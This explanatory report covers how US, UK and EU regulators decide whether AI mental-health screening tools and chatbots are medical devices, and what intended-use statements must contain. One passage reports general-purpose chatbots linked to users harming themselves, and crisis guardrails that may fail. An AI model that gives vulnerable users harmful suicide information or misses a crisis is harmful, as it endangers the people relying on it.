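# How AI mental-health tools are regulated: intended use, monitoring after release and incident reporting

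## What are AI mental-health screening tools, and who regulates them?

AI mental-health screening tools are software that estimates whether a person has, or is at risk of, a psychiatric condition such as depression or autism, to help someone decide whether further assessment is needed. They use questionnaires, health records, speech, video or conversation. Hospitals run some in the background, and people use others on their phones without a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversee the tools that count as medical devices. In the European Union, a device law and an AI law can both apply. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows it is for. Most mental-health apps on the US market are consumer wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed,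 according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers.

### The main kinds of tool

The simplest tools score questionnaires. Clinics have long used short forms, such as the Patient Health Questionnaire, that a nurse can add up by hand. In AI versions, software picks the questions or weighs the answers. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2026) describes a system that diagnosed mental disorders with 89% accuracy after 28 questions.

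Questionnaires depend on what people are willing to disclose. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts. The VA therefore also runs a suicide-risk model on its health records, through a programme called REACH VET that went national in 2017. Every month the model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator then alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the care plan and contacts the veteran. The original model used 61 variables, and the VA replaced it in June 2025. The new version uses 650 variables and draws on the records of more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex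 patients*.

Other tools analyse how a person speaks or looks. Kintsugi, a US company, built software that uses 20 seconds of speech from a telehealth call to flag possible depression or anxiety to the clinician. The company tested it against a structured clinical interview and submitted it to FDA. Its founder has since announced that Kintsugi has closed its commercial operations and released its core work openly (Chang, in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*). Other developers can now build on the software, but Kintsugi no longer sells or supports it.

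Diagnosis aids give a clinician evidence about a patient who is already being assessed. FDA has authorised aids for autism in children, which analyse patient data and return a statistical estimate of whether the child may have it. It has also authorised tests that measure inattention and impulsivity to help assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though these do not indicate whether the patient has it.

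It is unclear how many of these devices use AI. FDA wrote in its November 2025 briefing that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised was for mental health. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an article on an app maker's website, points out that FDA's list of AI devices includes six autism diagnosis aids. FDA classes autism as a mental illness in the same briefing, so its statement is correct only if autism diagnosis aids do not count as mental-health devices.

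Chatbots are the newest kind of screening tool. Limbic Access asks symptom questions of people who refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the English public service for anxiety and depression. Its maker, Limbic, tells public buyers that it can screen patients and help clinicians prioritise those at high risk. Limbic Access received UK certification as a Class IIa (medium-risk) medical device in January 2023, when the company said it predicted disorders with 93% accuracy (Carrington (2023), in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*). In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and a rival from Wysa on condition that the makers gather more evidence. A review of the two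 products in the database of INAHTA, an international network of health technology assessment agencies, found no relevant information on quality and accuracy, and no reports of harm.

The United States has no equivalent product. As of November 2026, FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT nonetheless do some of the same work. After reports linked them to users harming themselves, some developers added guardrails, which have to recognise a crisis before they can respond to it. Experts told GAO that some of these guardrails may not work.

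### How many people use them

Most published figures count people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health, a much broader group than people a tool has screened. In *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (23 November 2026), the UK regulator, the MHRA, cited research suggesting that 37% of UK adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It added that some of these chatbots may fall under device regulation while others may not.

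The number matches the result of a poll a year earlier of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, which the charity Mental Health UK commissioned and published in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Use was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 64%, and fell to 15% among those 55 and over. Among users, 66% had used general-purpose chatbots and 29% had used products built for mental health. Two-thirds found the chatbots beneficial, but 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These answers are self-reported, and a poll cannot establish what caused the harm.

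*Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a YouGov survey that found more reluctance: 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health, compared with 37% who ruled out future use in the charity's poll. The wording probably explains some of the gap, since the charity's poll asked about "wellbeing", which covers much that people would not describe as talking about their mental health.

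US estimates of how many young people use AI chatbots for mental health range from about one in eight adolescents and young adults, in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), to nearly one-fifth of those aged 12 to 21, according to GAO. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* gives 22% for adults.

Dedicated screening tools also assess large numbers of patients, often without the patients noticing. The VA model scores around 6 million people a month. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026) reports that Limbic's AI has supported more than 600,000 patients, though that total includes uses other than screening.

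### What the accuracy figures mean

Discussions of these tools often refer to three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it usually matters most to someone who has just received a positive result.

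Suppose 10,000 people take a depression screen with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and 1,000 of them are depressed. The screen flags 800 of the depressed people and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1,350 (15%) of the 9,000 who are not depressed.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,350 | 2,150 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,650 | 7,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

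Of the 2,150 flagged people, 800 are depressed, so the positive predictive value is 37%. Nearly two in three positive results are false alarms, even though both headline percentages look respectable.

The result also depends heavily on who takes the test. If only 2% of the 10,000 were depressed, the same tool would flag 160 people with depression and 1,470 without it, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 10%. If a developer instead tested the same tool on a sample that was half patients and half healthy volunteers, the value would rise to 84%.

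A single accuracy percentage is even less informative. The tool in the table gives the right answer for 8,450 people, or 84.5%. A tool that flagged nobody would be right for 9,000 people, or 90%, but would miss everyone with the condition. Figures such as Limbic's 93% therefore mean little unless the maker also states how common each condition was among the people tested and what kinds of error the tool made.

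### Why psychiatric screening is hard to check

The table depends on knowing who is depressed. No laboratory test can establish this for most psychiatric conditions, so developers compare their tools with a clinician's judgement, as Kintsugi did. But clinicians who interview the same patient sometimes disagree. When a tool and a clinician disagree, the data alone cannot show which was wrong.

Suicide is a more definite outcome, but it is rare and may happen long after the prediction. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, applied the 2017 version of the VA model to five months of data from 2018. In an average month, there were 6.28 million patients and 179 suicides. The model placed 6,276 patients in its high-risk group, and 3.4 of them died by suicide within 30 days. Its positive predictive value was therefore 0.054%,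 and 98.1% of the deaths were outside the group. Even a perfect model would have had a positive predictive value of only about 2.8%, because there were far fewer deaths than places in the group. The model did better on suicide attempts and deaths combined, with a positive predictive value of 5.2%, but it still missed 85.5% of cases.

These numbers may understate the model's accuracy because clinicians acted on its flags. Some correctly flagged patients may have survived because they received care, and the data would count them as false alarms. This problem affects any tool already in use, though Harris and colleagues think the effect was small here. An earlier evaluation had linked the programme to a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, but to no change in deaths. According to McCarthy, the follow-up *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans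 at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) also found no reduction in deaths. The programme did bring more completed appointments and safety plans, so a model that predicts deaths poorly can still direct useful care.

The problem extends beyond the VA. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. They calculated that a fairly good algorithm, one that flags future cases at ten times the rate of non-cases, would have a positive predictive value of 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 66% for repeat self-harm among people leaving hospital after self-harm. They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The 66% figure alone would not support so strong a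 conclusion, but most of the studies also had a high or unclear risk of bias.

Missed cases are the hardest errors to count, because a person whom a tool wrongly clears may never be assessed again, leaving the mistake undiscovered. Even for suicides, reports from the VA's own sites identify only about one in three among its patients, according to McCarthy, and the VA relies on national death records for a fuller count. The maker of a consumer app will seldom have comparable data, but would need similar follow-up to check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of people given a 20% risk turn out to be cases. Researchers do not reliably record harms in clinical trials either. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies are inconsistent in tracking worsening symptoms and inappropriate responses to crises.

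### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

The FDA, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the federal device law and reviews many devices before they go on sale, with stricter requirements for riskier ones. The MHRA enforces the UK's device rules, but independent approved bodies certify most higher-risk devices. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, and the AI Act adds duties that depend on an AI system's risk. National authorities enforce both.

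US states have acted fastest on chatbots. Their legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Professional bodies, such as the American Psychological Association, advise clinicians who use or recommend the tools, and sometimes the public.

The documents these institutions produce differ greatly in legal force. A law, whether a statute or a regulation made under one, binds the people it covers, and an authority can penalise those who break it. The US definition of a medical device is set in law. A bill has no legal force until it passes.

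Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law and plans to apply it. It is usually not binding, so companies may meet the legal requirement in another way, but most follow it because the same regulator will judge their product. Guidance can also loosen the rules in practice. FDA has said that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain low-risk software, such as an app that offers a daily coping skill to patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. This policy is called enforcement discretion, and FDA can change it.

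A discussion paper comes before guidance and carries less weight. In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind modern chatbots. FDA raised the idea of testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and asked for comments by 19 October. On its page for the paper, FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Manufacturers are not required to follow it. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

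Professional advice, such as the American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025), does not legally bind manufacturers, but a licensing board or court may consult it when deciding whether a psychologist or psychiatrist practised with reasonable care.

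## When does a mental-health tool count as a medical device?

A mental-health tool counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disorder. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all start from this rule. How well the tool works doesn't affect whether it counts. Two apps can run the same model and make the same mistakes, yet only one may need approval before it goes on sale if their makers intend different uses. The three systems differ in what they accept as evidence of intent, which software they exempt and how they classify the risk of the tools they regulate.

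### The US definition

The US legal definition of a device includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention. A tool can meet this definition without delivering a diagnosis. In its November 2025 briefing, FDA counted any digital product that contributes to assessing, evaluating or monitoring a psychiatric patient as a diagnostic device, so a screening tool would qualify.

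The harder step is to establish what the maker intends. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, lists three kinds of evidence that can show this intent: what they say or write, how they designed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. "Objective" means that FDA judges from the evidence and need not accept the maker's own account.

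FDA last rewrote its intended-use regulation in 2021. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), concluded that a maker's promotional claims were no longer central to determining intended use. FDA said at the time that it could establish intended use without a promotional claim, using any relevant evidence, including circumstantial evidence. If a company built a voice app that outputs depression scores and sold it only to psychiatric clinics, it would struggle to show that the app is a wellness product, even if its website called it one.

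Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 by adding section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes several kinds of software. The two exclusions that matter for mental health cover software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that advises clinicians.

### Wellness products in the United States

The lifestyle exclusion applies only to software that is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance reissued on 6 January, explains how FDA interprets the exclusion and adds a broader policy. Under that policy, if a product is only for general wellness and poses a low risk, FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device.

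Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends largely on how its maker words its claims. Under FDA's policy, a company can say that its app promotes relaxation, manages stress, tracks sleep or boosts self-esteem, but not that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder or that a computer game will diagnose or treat autism. FDA also permits some claims that mention a chronic condition, if experts generally accept that healthy habits help with it. For example, software that records sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". These claims must use the wording "may help living well with" or "may help to reduce the risk of".

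No equivalent formula exists for screening. FDA says a product falls outside the policy if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, or if its stated purpose is to screen for a disease. FDA also rules out any reference to a specific disease, which, taken literally, would disqualify its own anxiety example. These exclusions follow a passage about sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, so FDA probably had those products in mind, but it does not say so.

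A wellness app may still suggest that a user see a professional when a result falls outside the normal range for wellness use. The notice must not name a disease, call the result abnormal or give a clinical threshold, and the app must not send ongoing alerts to manage a disease. The notice could therefore read "you may want to talk to a professional about this", but not "your answers suggest depression".

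The update seems to have changed little for mental-health software. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found that FDA kept its definition of a wellness product but allowed more leeway, and that the new examples focus on wearables. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* noted that the guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, and that questions remain about generative AI.

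### Software that advises clinicians

The other exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide about a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January, sets out the four conditions in the law. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or a sensor.
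2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Tools that analyse speech will probably fail the first condition. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses the sound of users coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis. A tool that analyses speech for signs of depression, as Kintsugi's did, works in much the same way. Apps that advise the public fail the third condition, because FDA regards software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. The exclusion is therefore mainly useful to makers of tools that read questionnaires or health records and report to a clinician.

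The January revision helps some of those makers. FDA holds that software fails the third condition if it gives one specific diagnosis or instruction, because it then directs the clinician instead of offering options. But FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA's examples include software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease and software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results.

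FDA does not extend this leniency to urgent decisions. The device rules still apply to software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, and to software that detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm. FDA gives no comparable psychiatric example. By analogy, a tool that tells a doctor how likely a patient is to have depression might be exempt from the rules, while one that warns of an imminent suicide attempt would not. It is unclear whether the rules would apply to a 30-day suicide prediction, such as the VA's.

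The fourth condition is difficult for AI to meet. FDA describes software that ranks depression treatments for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It classes this software as a device because the clinician cannot read the full studies or see which ones best matched the patient. In another example, a model trained on 100,000 mammography cases is a device because clinicians could not tell which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables most influenced its advice. In both examples, the maker could fix the problem by disclosing more, without making the software more accurate. But a list of 650 variables, the number in the VA's current model, would not help a busy clinician much.

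Lawyers disagreed about how much FDA had relaxed its oversight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described both January documents as taking a more hands-off approach that would let more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found useful clarifications in the decision-support guidance but no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Covington's reading fits screening apps for the public, which gained almost nothing from that guidance, but McDermott's is more convincing for tools that report to clinicians.

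### Enforcement discretion and US risk classes

Besides the app that offers a daily coping skill, FDA's 2025 briefing gives another example of software under enforcement discretion, a product that provides reminders, educational information or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Neither product assesses anyone. A screening tool would have a weaker case for enforcement discretion, because FDA focuses its oversight on software that could endanger a patient if it malfunctioned, and a screening tool could do so by wrongly clearing someone who is suicidal.

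FDA puts the devices that it does regulate into three classes. Class I has the lightest controls, and most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. Class III has the strictest controls. For high-risk devices, the maker usually needs premarket approval, which requires independent proof that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need review take one of two routes:

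- **510(k) notification:** the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo request:** the maker asks FDA to classify a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no such predecessor.

A new kind of screening tool is likely to need the De Novo route. Kintsugi planned to take this route for its voice tool, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). FDA says new moderate-risk devices of this sort would probably have to meet special controls, which in the past have included clinical data and specific labelling.

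### The UK test: medical purpose

UK law defines a device much as US law does, as a product intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance that the regulator MHRA last updated in July 2026, splits this definition into two criteria. Software is a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality.

To have a medical purpose, a product must perform a clinical task, such as screening, triage, risk assessment or monitoring, and target a clinical condition or symptom. An app that monitors anxiety levels meets both requirements. An app that monitors mental performance in sport meets only the first, because it does not target a condition or symptom.

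MHRA illustrates the boundary with three statements about a sleep product:

| What the maker says | Medical purpose? |
|---|---|
| It supports treatment of poor sleep, only for wellbeing and at levels below a diagnosable condition | No |
| It supports treatment of poor sleep, which may be part of a condition such as insomnia disorder or major depression | Yes |
| It helps improve sleep and can prevent depression and anxiety | Yes |

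The software could be identical in all three cases. The MHRA is stricter than the FDA in some respects. It considers a product that reduces stress for people with epilepsy to have a medical purpose, even if the stress is mild, because the users have a diagnosed condition. A US company might be able to sell a similar product with a "living well with" claim.

MHRA also looks beyond the maker's stated purpose. In one example, a company's website says its app is for wellbeing, but its social media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of developing depression. In a variation, family doctors regularly recommend the app to patients with moderate depression. Either fact can imply a medical purpose. The company must then treat the app as a medical device, or remove the suggestions and make sure health professionals do not recommend it. An app also shows signs of a medical purpose if an NHS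 service uses it, or if it includes a clinical questionnaire and lets people continue whatever they score.

### The UK test: functionality

A product with a medical purpose falls outside the UK medical device rules if its software has low functionality. MHRA considers functionality low if the software only stores or passes on information, shows fixed content as a digital book would, or makes a calculation that the user can easily check. It considers functionality high if the software uses AI to process information, provides interactive or personalised content, or makes calculations that users cannot easily check.

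An app that adds up a person's score on the PHQ-9, the nine-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire, can stay outside device regulation, even though it screens for depression. The questionnaire asks how often the person has had each symptom in the past two weeks and gives each answer 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. In the MHRA's worked example, the answers add up to 12, which means moderate depression. The app can also plot the scores on a graph every two weeks without becoming a device. If it adds a red flag based on the average and standard deviation of past scores, it becomes a device, because users can no longer check the result easily.

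Passing the same nine answers to an AI model would also make the app a device, even if the model's result always matched the sum. MHRA is concerned with whether a user could notice a mistake. Even for a version that only adds up the answers, the maker must explain what the questionnaire is for, its limits, how researchers developed it and how the scoring works. The maker must also run studies showing that typical users can spot a wrong score without a calculator.

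The exemption for simple sums comes from UK guidance, so makers can rely on it only when they seek the UK's own safety mark, UKCA. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, and many app stores treat the whole UK as one market. The MHRA therefore tells companies that sell devices through those stores to meet both UK and EU rules, so a phone app may get little benefit from the exemption.

Australia may exempt more tools from regulation. *Developing policy and regulation for the safer use of artificial intelligence technologies* (Maidment, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI chatbot that asks the PHQ-9 questions, scores the answers and uses established cut-offs to recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers think the chatbot would probably fall outside regulation if it explicitly referred to the guidelines of the region's college of psychiatrists, because Australia exempts some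 software that follows established clinical guidelines. This is their interpretation, not a ruling by the Australian regulator. In the UK, the chatbot would probably be a medical device, because the MHRA classes even a generative AI chatbot that collects sign-in details and symptoms as high functionality. In the United States, it would not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, because it advises the patient directly.

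### EU and UK risk classes

The EU definition of a medical device explicitly includes the prediction and prognosis of disease. UK law mentions neither, but the MHRA treats prediction as a form of diagnosis, which narrows the difference. To count as a device in either the EU or the UK, software has to do more than store, transmit or search for information.

The larger difference is in the risk classes, which rise from I through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. MHRA, which quotes the rule for companies that sell in both markets, expects almost all mental-health software that qualifies as a device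 to be at least Class IIa in the EU. A suicide-risk tool could arguably belong in Class III, because a missed case may end in death, though MHRA does not discuss that example.

The UK still classifies software under rules taken from older EU directives. A diagnostic tool is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and most other mental-health software is in Class I. The MHRA interprets direct diagnosis broadly, so that it includes a tool that reports the probability of a mental health condition if clinicians treat the output as decisive when they triage patients or choose their treatment. For a tool that members of the public use by themselves, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis.

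A UK maker can argue for Class I if clinicians do not rely on its tool in this way. It must have evidence of this before the product goes on sale and keep checking afterwards. The MHRA suggests, for example, that the software could prompt clinicians to record what other information they used, and flag cases where they overruled it.

A maker can certify a Class I device itself, but an independent body has to assess devices in Class IIa and above. In the EU, that outside assessment also brings a device under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Armoundas and Singh, 2026, *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*). Most AI screening tools that are devices in the EU will therefore have to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act.

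US regulation can be lighter than UK regulation for a tool that serves clinicians. Suppose patients answer questions on a screen and AI gives their clinician a list of likely disorders. In the UK, the tool would normally be a Class IIa device if the clinician relied on the list, and Limbic Access has that classification. In the US, the same tool might not be regulated as a device at all if it explained its reasoning well enough.

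### One app under two claims

Imagine a phone app that listens to 30 seconds of a user's speech each day and sometimes reports "low mood". An AI model makes the judgement. The company could say that the app helps people notice everyday dips in mood, for wellbeing only and not for anyone with a mental health condition. Or it could say that the app flags possible depression, so that users can decide whether to see a doctor. No regulator has ruled on this invented product, but the rules point to these results:

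| | "Notice everyday dips in mood" | "Flags possible depression" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably a wellness product that FDA would not examine | A device, probably Class II through the De Novo route |
| United Kingdom | Probably not a device, if nothing else implies a medical purpose | A device, probably Class IIa |
| European Union | Probably not a device | A device, at least Class IIa, and a high-risk AI system |

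In the United States, the first claim could fall under the wellness exclusion because it names no disease and the app does not touch the body. FDA's list of wellness functions does not include mood, but it does include stress management and self-esteem, which are similar. The company's main risk is the app's design. If the company trained the model on data from patients diagnosed with depression and set the app to report "low mood" whenever depression became likely, FDA could treat those choices as evidence of a medical purpose. Neither exclusion would apply to the second claim, because the app looks for a disease and reports to the public.

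UK regulators would focus on the app's purpose, because its use of AI already makes its functionality high. The phrase "low mood" is risky in the UK because the MHRA treats it as a clinical symptom if the maker implies that the product could suit people who have a diagnosis or symptoms serious enough for one. A UK company would therefore need to say clearly that the app is only for milder problems, whereas a US company could avoid mentioning a disease.

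The model would flag the same people and make the same errors under both claims, but only the second claim would require someone outside the company to check the evidence before the app went on sale.

### Should the maker's stated intent decide?

Critics think this gives companies too much control. According to FDA's summary of its November 2025 advisory meeting, Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that wellness tools and mental-health devices overlap, and that vulnerable users may quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market for another purpose but people use as mental-health tools. A company that sells an app for everyday stress cannot easily keep people with severe depression from using it.

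How a company describes its tool can also determine which agency regulates it. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, describe a US system in which the FDA strictly regulates clinical tools, while the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, regulates wellbeing tools fairly lightly. They write that the two groups of tools have overlapping benefits and risks in practice. A company that disclaims any medical purpose can therefore hope for lighter regulation.

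Companies have good reason to try to keep their tools from being regulated as medical devices. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that once operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while it was seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shutdown partly to the FDA's uncertainty about how to regulate such a product, and partly to competition from newer chatbots whose makers did not seek approval.

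Makers of wellness apps respond that the current rules already work. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, told the meeting that FDA's policies already address the main risks of low-risk wellness tools and urged the agency not to add overly prescriptive rules. When a committee member asked how Ash's users learn the difference between wellness and medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app cannot diagnose and that users need professional care alongside it.

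Armoundas and Singh point out that a disclaimer does not settle whether a product is a medical device in either the United States or the EU. Their example is OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a medical device. If a company promotes a product for diagnosis, or the product performs that function, the disclaimer does not protect it. The US regulation on intended use and the MHRA's social media example support the same conclusion.

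FDA can infer a medical purpose from a product's design despite a disclaimer, but it has to examine the product first. It has said that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, and in practice the maker first judges whether its product is one. A carefully worded app whose design suggests a medical purpose may therefore never attract FDA's attention.

Hull's argument also depends on what "low risk" means. Under FDA's policy, a product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. FDA's examples of risky products include tanning lamps, lasers and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity. None involves software that misses a crisis or falsely reassures a depressed person. The third criterion is broad enough to cover such software, but FDA has not said that it does. FDA also warns that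 falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. The existing rules therefore do cover wellness apps, as Hull says, but mainly by leaving them without FDA oversight.

The UK approach comes closer to answering the critics, because MHRA tells makers to monitor how people actually use their products. One weakness is that a company cannot easily stop family doctors from recommending its app. The approach could also discourage makers of wellness apps from finding out how ill their users are. A company that gives users a depression questionnaire and lets everyone continue regardless of their score signals a medical purpose, which it could avoid doing by never measuring symptoms.

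FDA's advisers asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. FDA reissued its wellness guidance two months later without providing such definitions for generative AI.

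## What must an intended-use statement say?

An intended-use statement must set out what a tool does, for which condition and patients, who uses it, and how its result should affect the user's decisions. Regulators judge the maker's evidence against this statement, so its wording determines how much the maker has to prove. For example, a maker that claims its tool screens adults for depression needs evidence that it works in 80-year-olds, unless it limits the claim to adults under 65.

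The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use (its purpose or function) from its indications for use (the condition and patients it is for). The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) makes a similar distinction and asks UK makers to state both together. The document is guidance, but the duties it is based on are legally binding. The MHRA treats a poorly defined purpose as a potentially serious failure to meet those duties, for example because users may lack the information they need to use the software safely.

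### The elements of a full statement

The MHRA's guidance has four headings: what the software does, its patients, its users and its environment. MHRA's form for digital mental-health products also asks where in a patient's care the product fits, who should not use it and what harm it could do. Makers fill in this form when they ask the regulator about a specific product. IMDRF (2025), a document on describing device software from an international forum of regulators, notes that such software can take its inputs from people, medical devices or other products, and can send its output to any of them. US makers must also settle whether the tool needs a prescription. Combining these sources gives nine elements:

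| Element | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Condition | No trial can test a claim to detect "mental health problems" in general |
| Patients and their ages | A tool that works in adults may fail in teenagers |
| User | A psychiatrist may question a result that a member of the public would accept |
| Setting | Depression is more common in a psychiatric clinic than among the public, which changes the share of false alarms |
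| Input | A model trained on clear telehealth audio may do worse on noisy phone recordings |
| Output | A probability, a yes-or-no flag and a severity score need different tests |
| Role in the decision | A wrong flag does less damage if it only prompts an interview than if it decides who gets treatment |
| Prescription or open sale | Without a prescriber, the maker must show that people can use the tool safely by themselves |
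| Exclusions | A group that the maker does not exclude may count as part of the intended population |

The NHS warns developers that the MHRA interprets each element of the statement as broadly as possible. If the maker does not specify the patients, for example, the MHRA assumes the largest possible population, and the maker needs evidence for all of it. The MHRA also suggests checking whether the maker could run a trial to show that the software does what the statement claims. If not, the statement is probably unsuitable.

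The MHRA uses a fictional tool for detecting gall bladder cancer to show what can happen when a product's intended use doesn't match its evidence. The maker wanted family doctors to use the tool on adults aged 18 to 70, but its data came from specialist radiographers at one centre and from patients aged 43 to 79, more than 80% of them women. The maker had to run a new study with family doctors and narrow the age range to 45 to 75, and the product reached the market two years late. A company could make the same mistake by developing a depression screen on psychiatric inpatients and then selling it to family doctors.

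The maker of a product with several functions needs evidence for each one. If software screens for depression, autism and psychosis, proof that it detects depression will not cover the other two. The MHRA advises makers to separate unrelated functions into purposes that a trial can test.

### Rewriting a vague claim

*Kintsugi Mindfull Wellness, Inc*, a US National Science Foundation profile of Kintsugi, a company in the agency's 2020 start-up programme, says its voice software "can detect if an individual may require further screening for depression and anxiety" using 20 seconds of speech. This covers the conditions and the input, but omits details that a device application needs and a publicity page does not: the patients' ages and language, who acts on the result, and who should not use the software.

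A full statement for an invented product of the same kind might read:

> This prescription software helps primary care clinicians decide whether to assess a patient for major depressive disorder. It analyses 20 seconds of English speech, recorded during a telehealth appointment, from adults aged 22 to 65 who have no current diagnosis of depression. It reports "assessment suggested", "assessment not suggested" or "no result". Clinicians must not diagnose depression from the result alone, and should assess any patient who worries them, whatever the software reports. The software does not assess suicide risk. It must not be used for people under 22, or for people with an illness or medication that affects their speech.

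The new version drops anxiety, which would need its own evidence. It also includes instructions for the clinician when the software finds nothing, because a false "not suggested" result could end the search for a diagnosis.

The MHRA gives a similar example for a tool that detects diabetic eye disease. It narrows "patients with diabetes" to adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, because the maker trained the model only on that group. It also specifies a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%, which buyers can check. Each restriction makes the market smaller, but the maker can add patients or conditions later, when it has the evidence.

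### How authorised products word theirs

In its November 2025 briefing, FDA wrote that every digital mental-health device it had authorised was for a specific condition, and that most needed a prescription. In July 2026, FDA cleared Motivista, which has an even narrower use. It treats only the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026).

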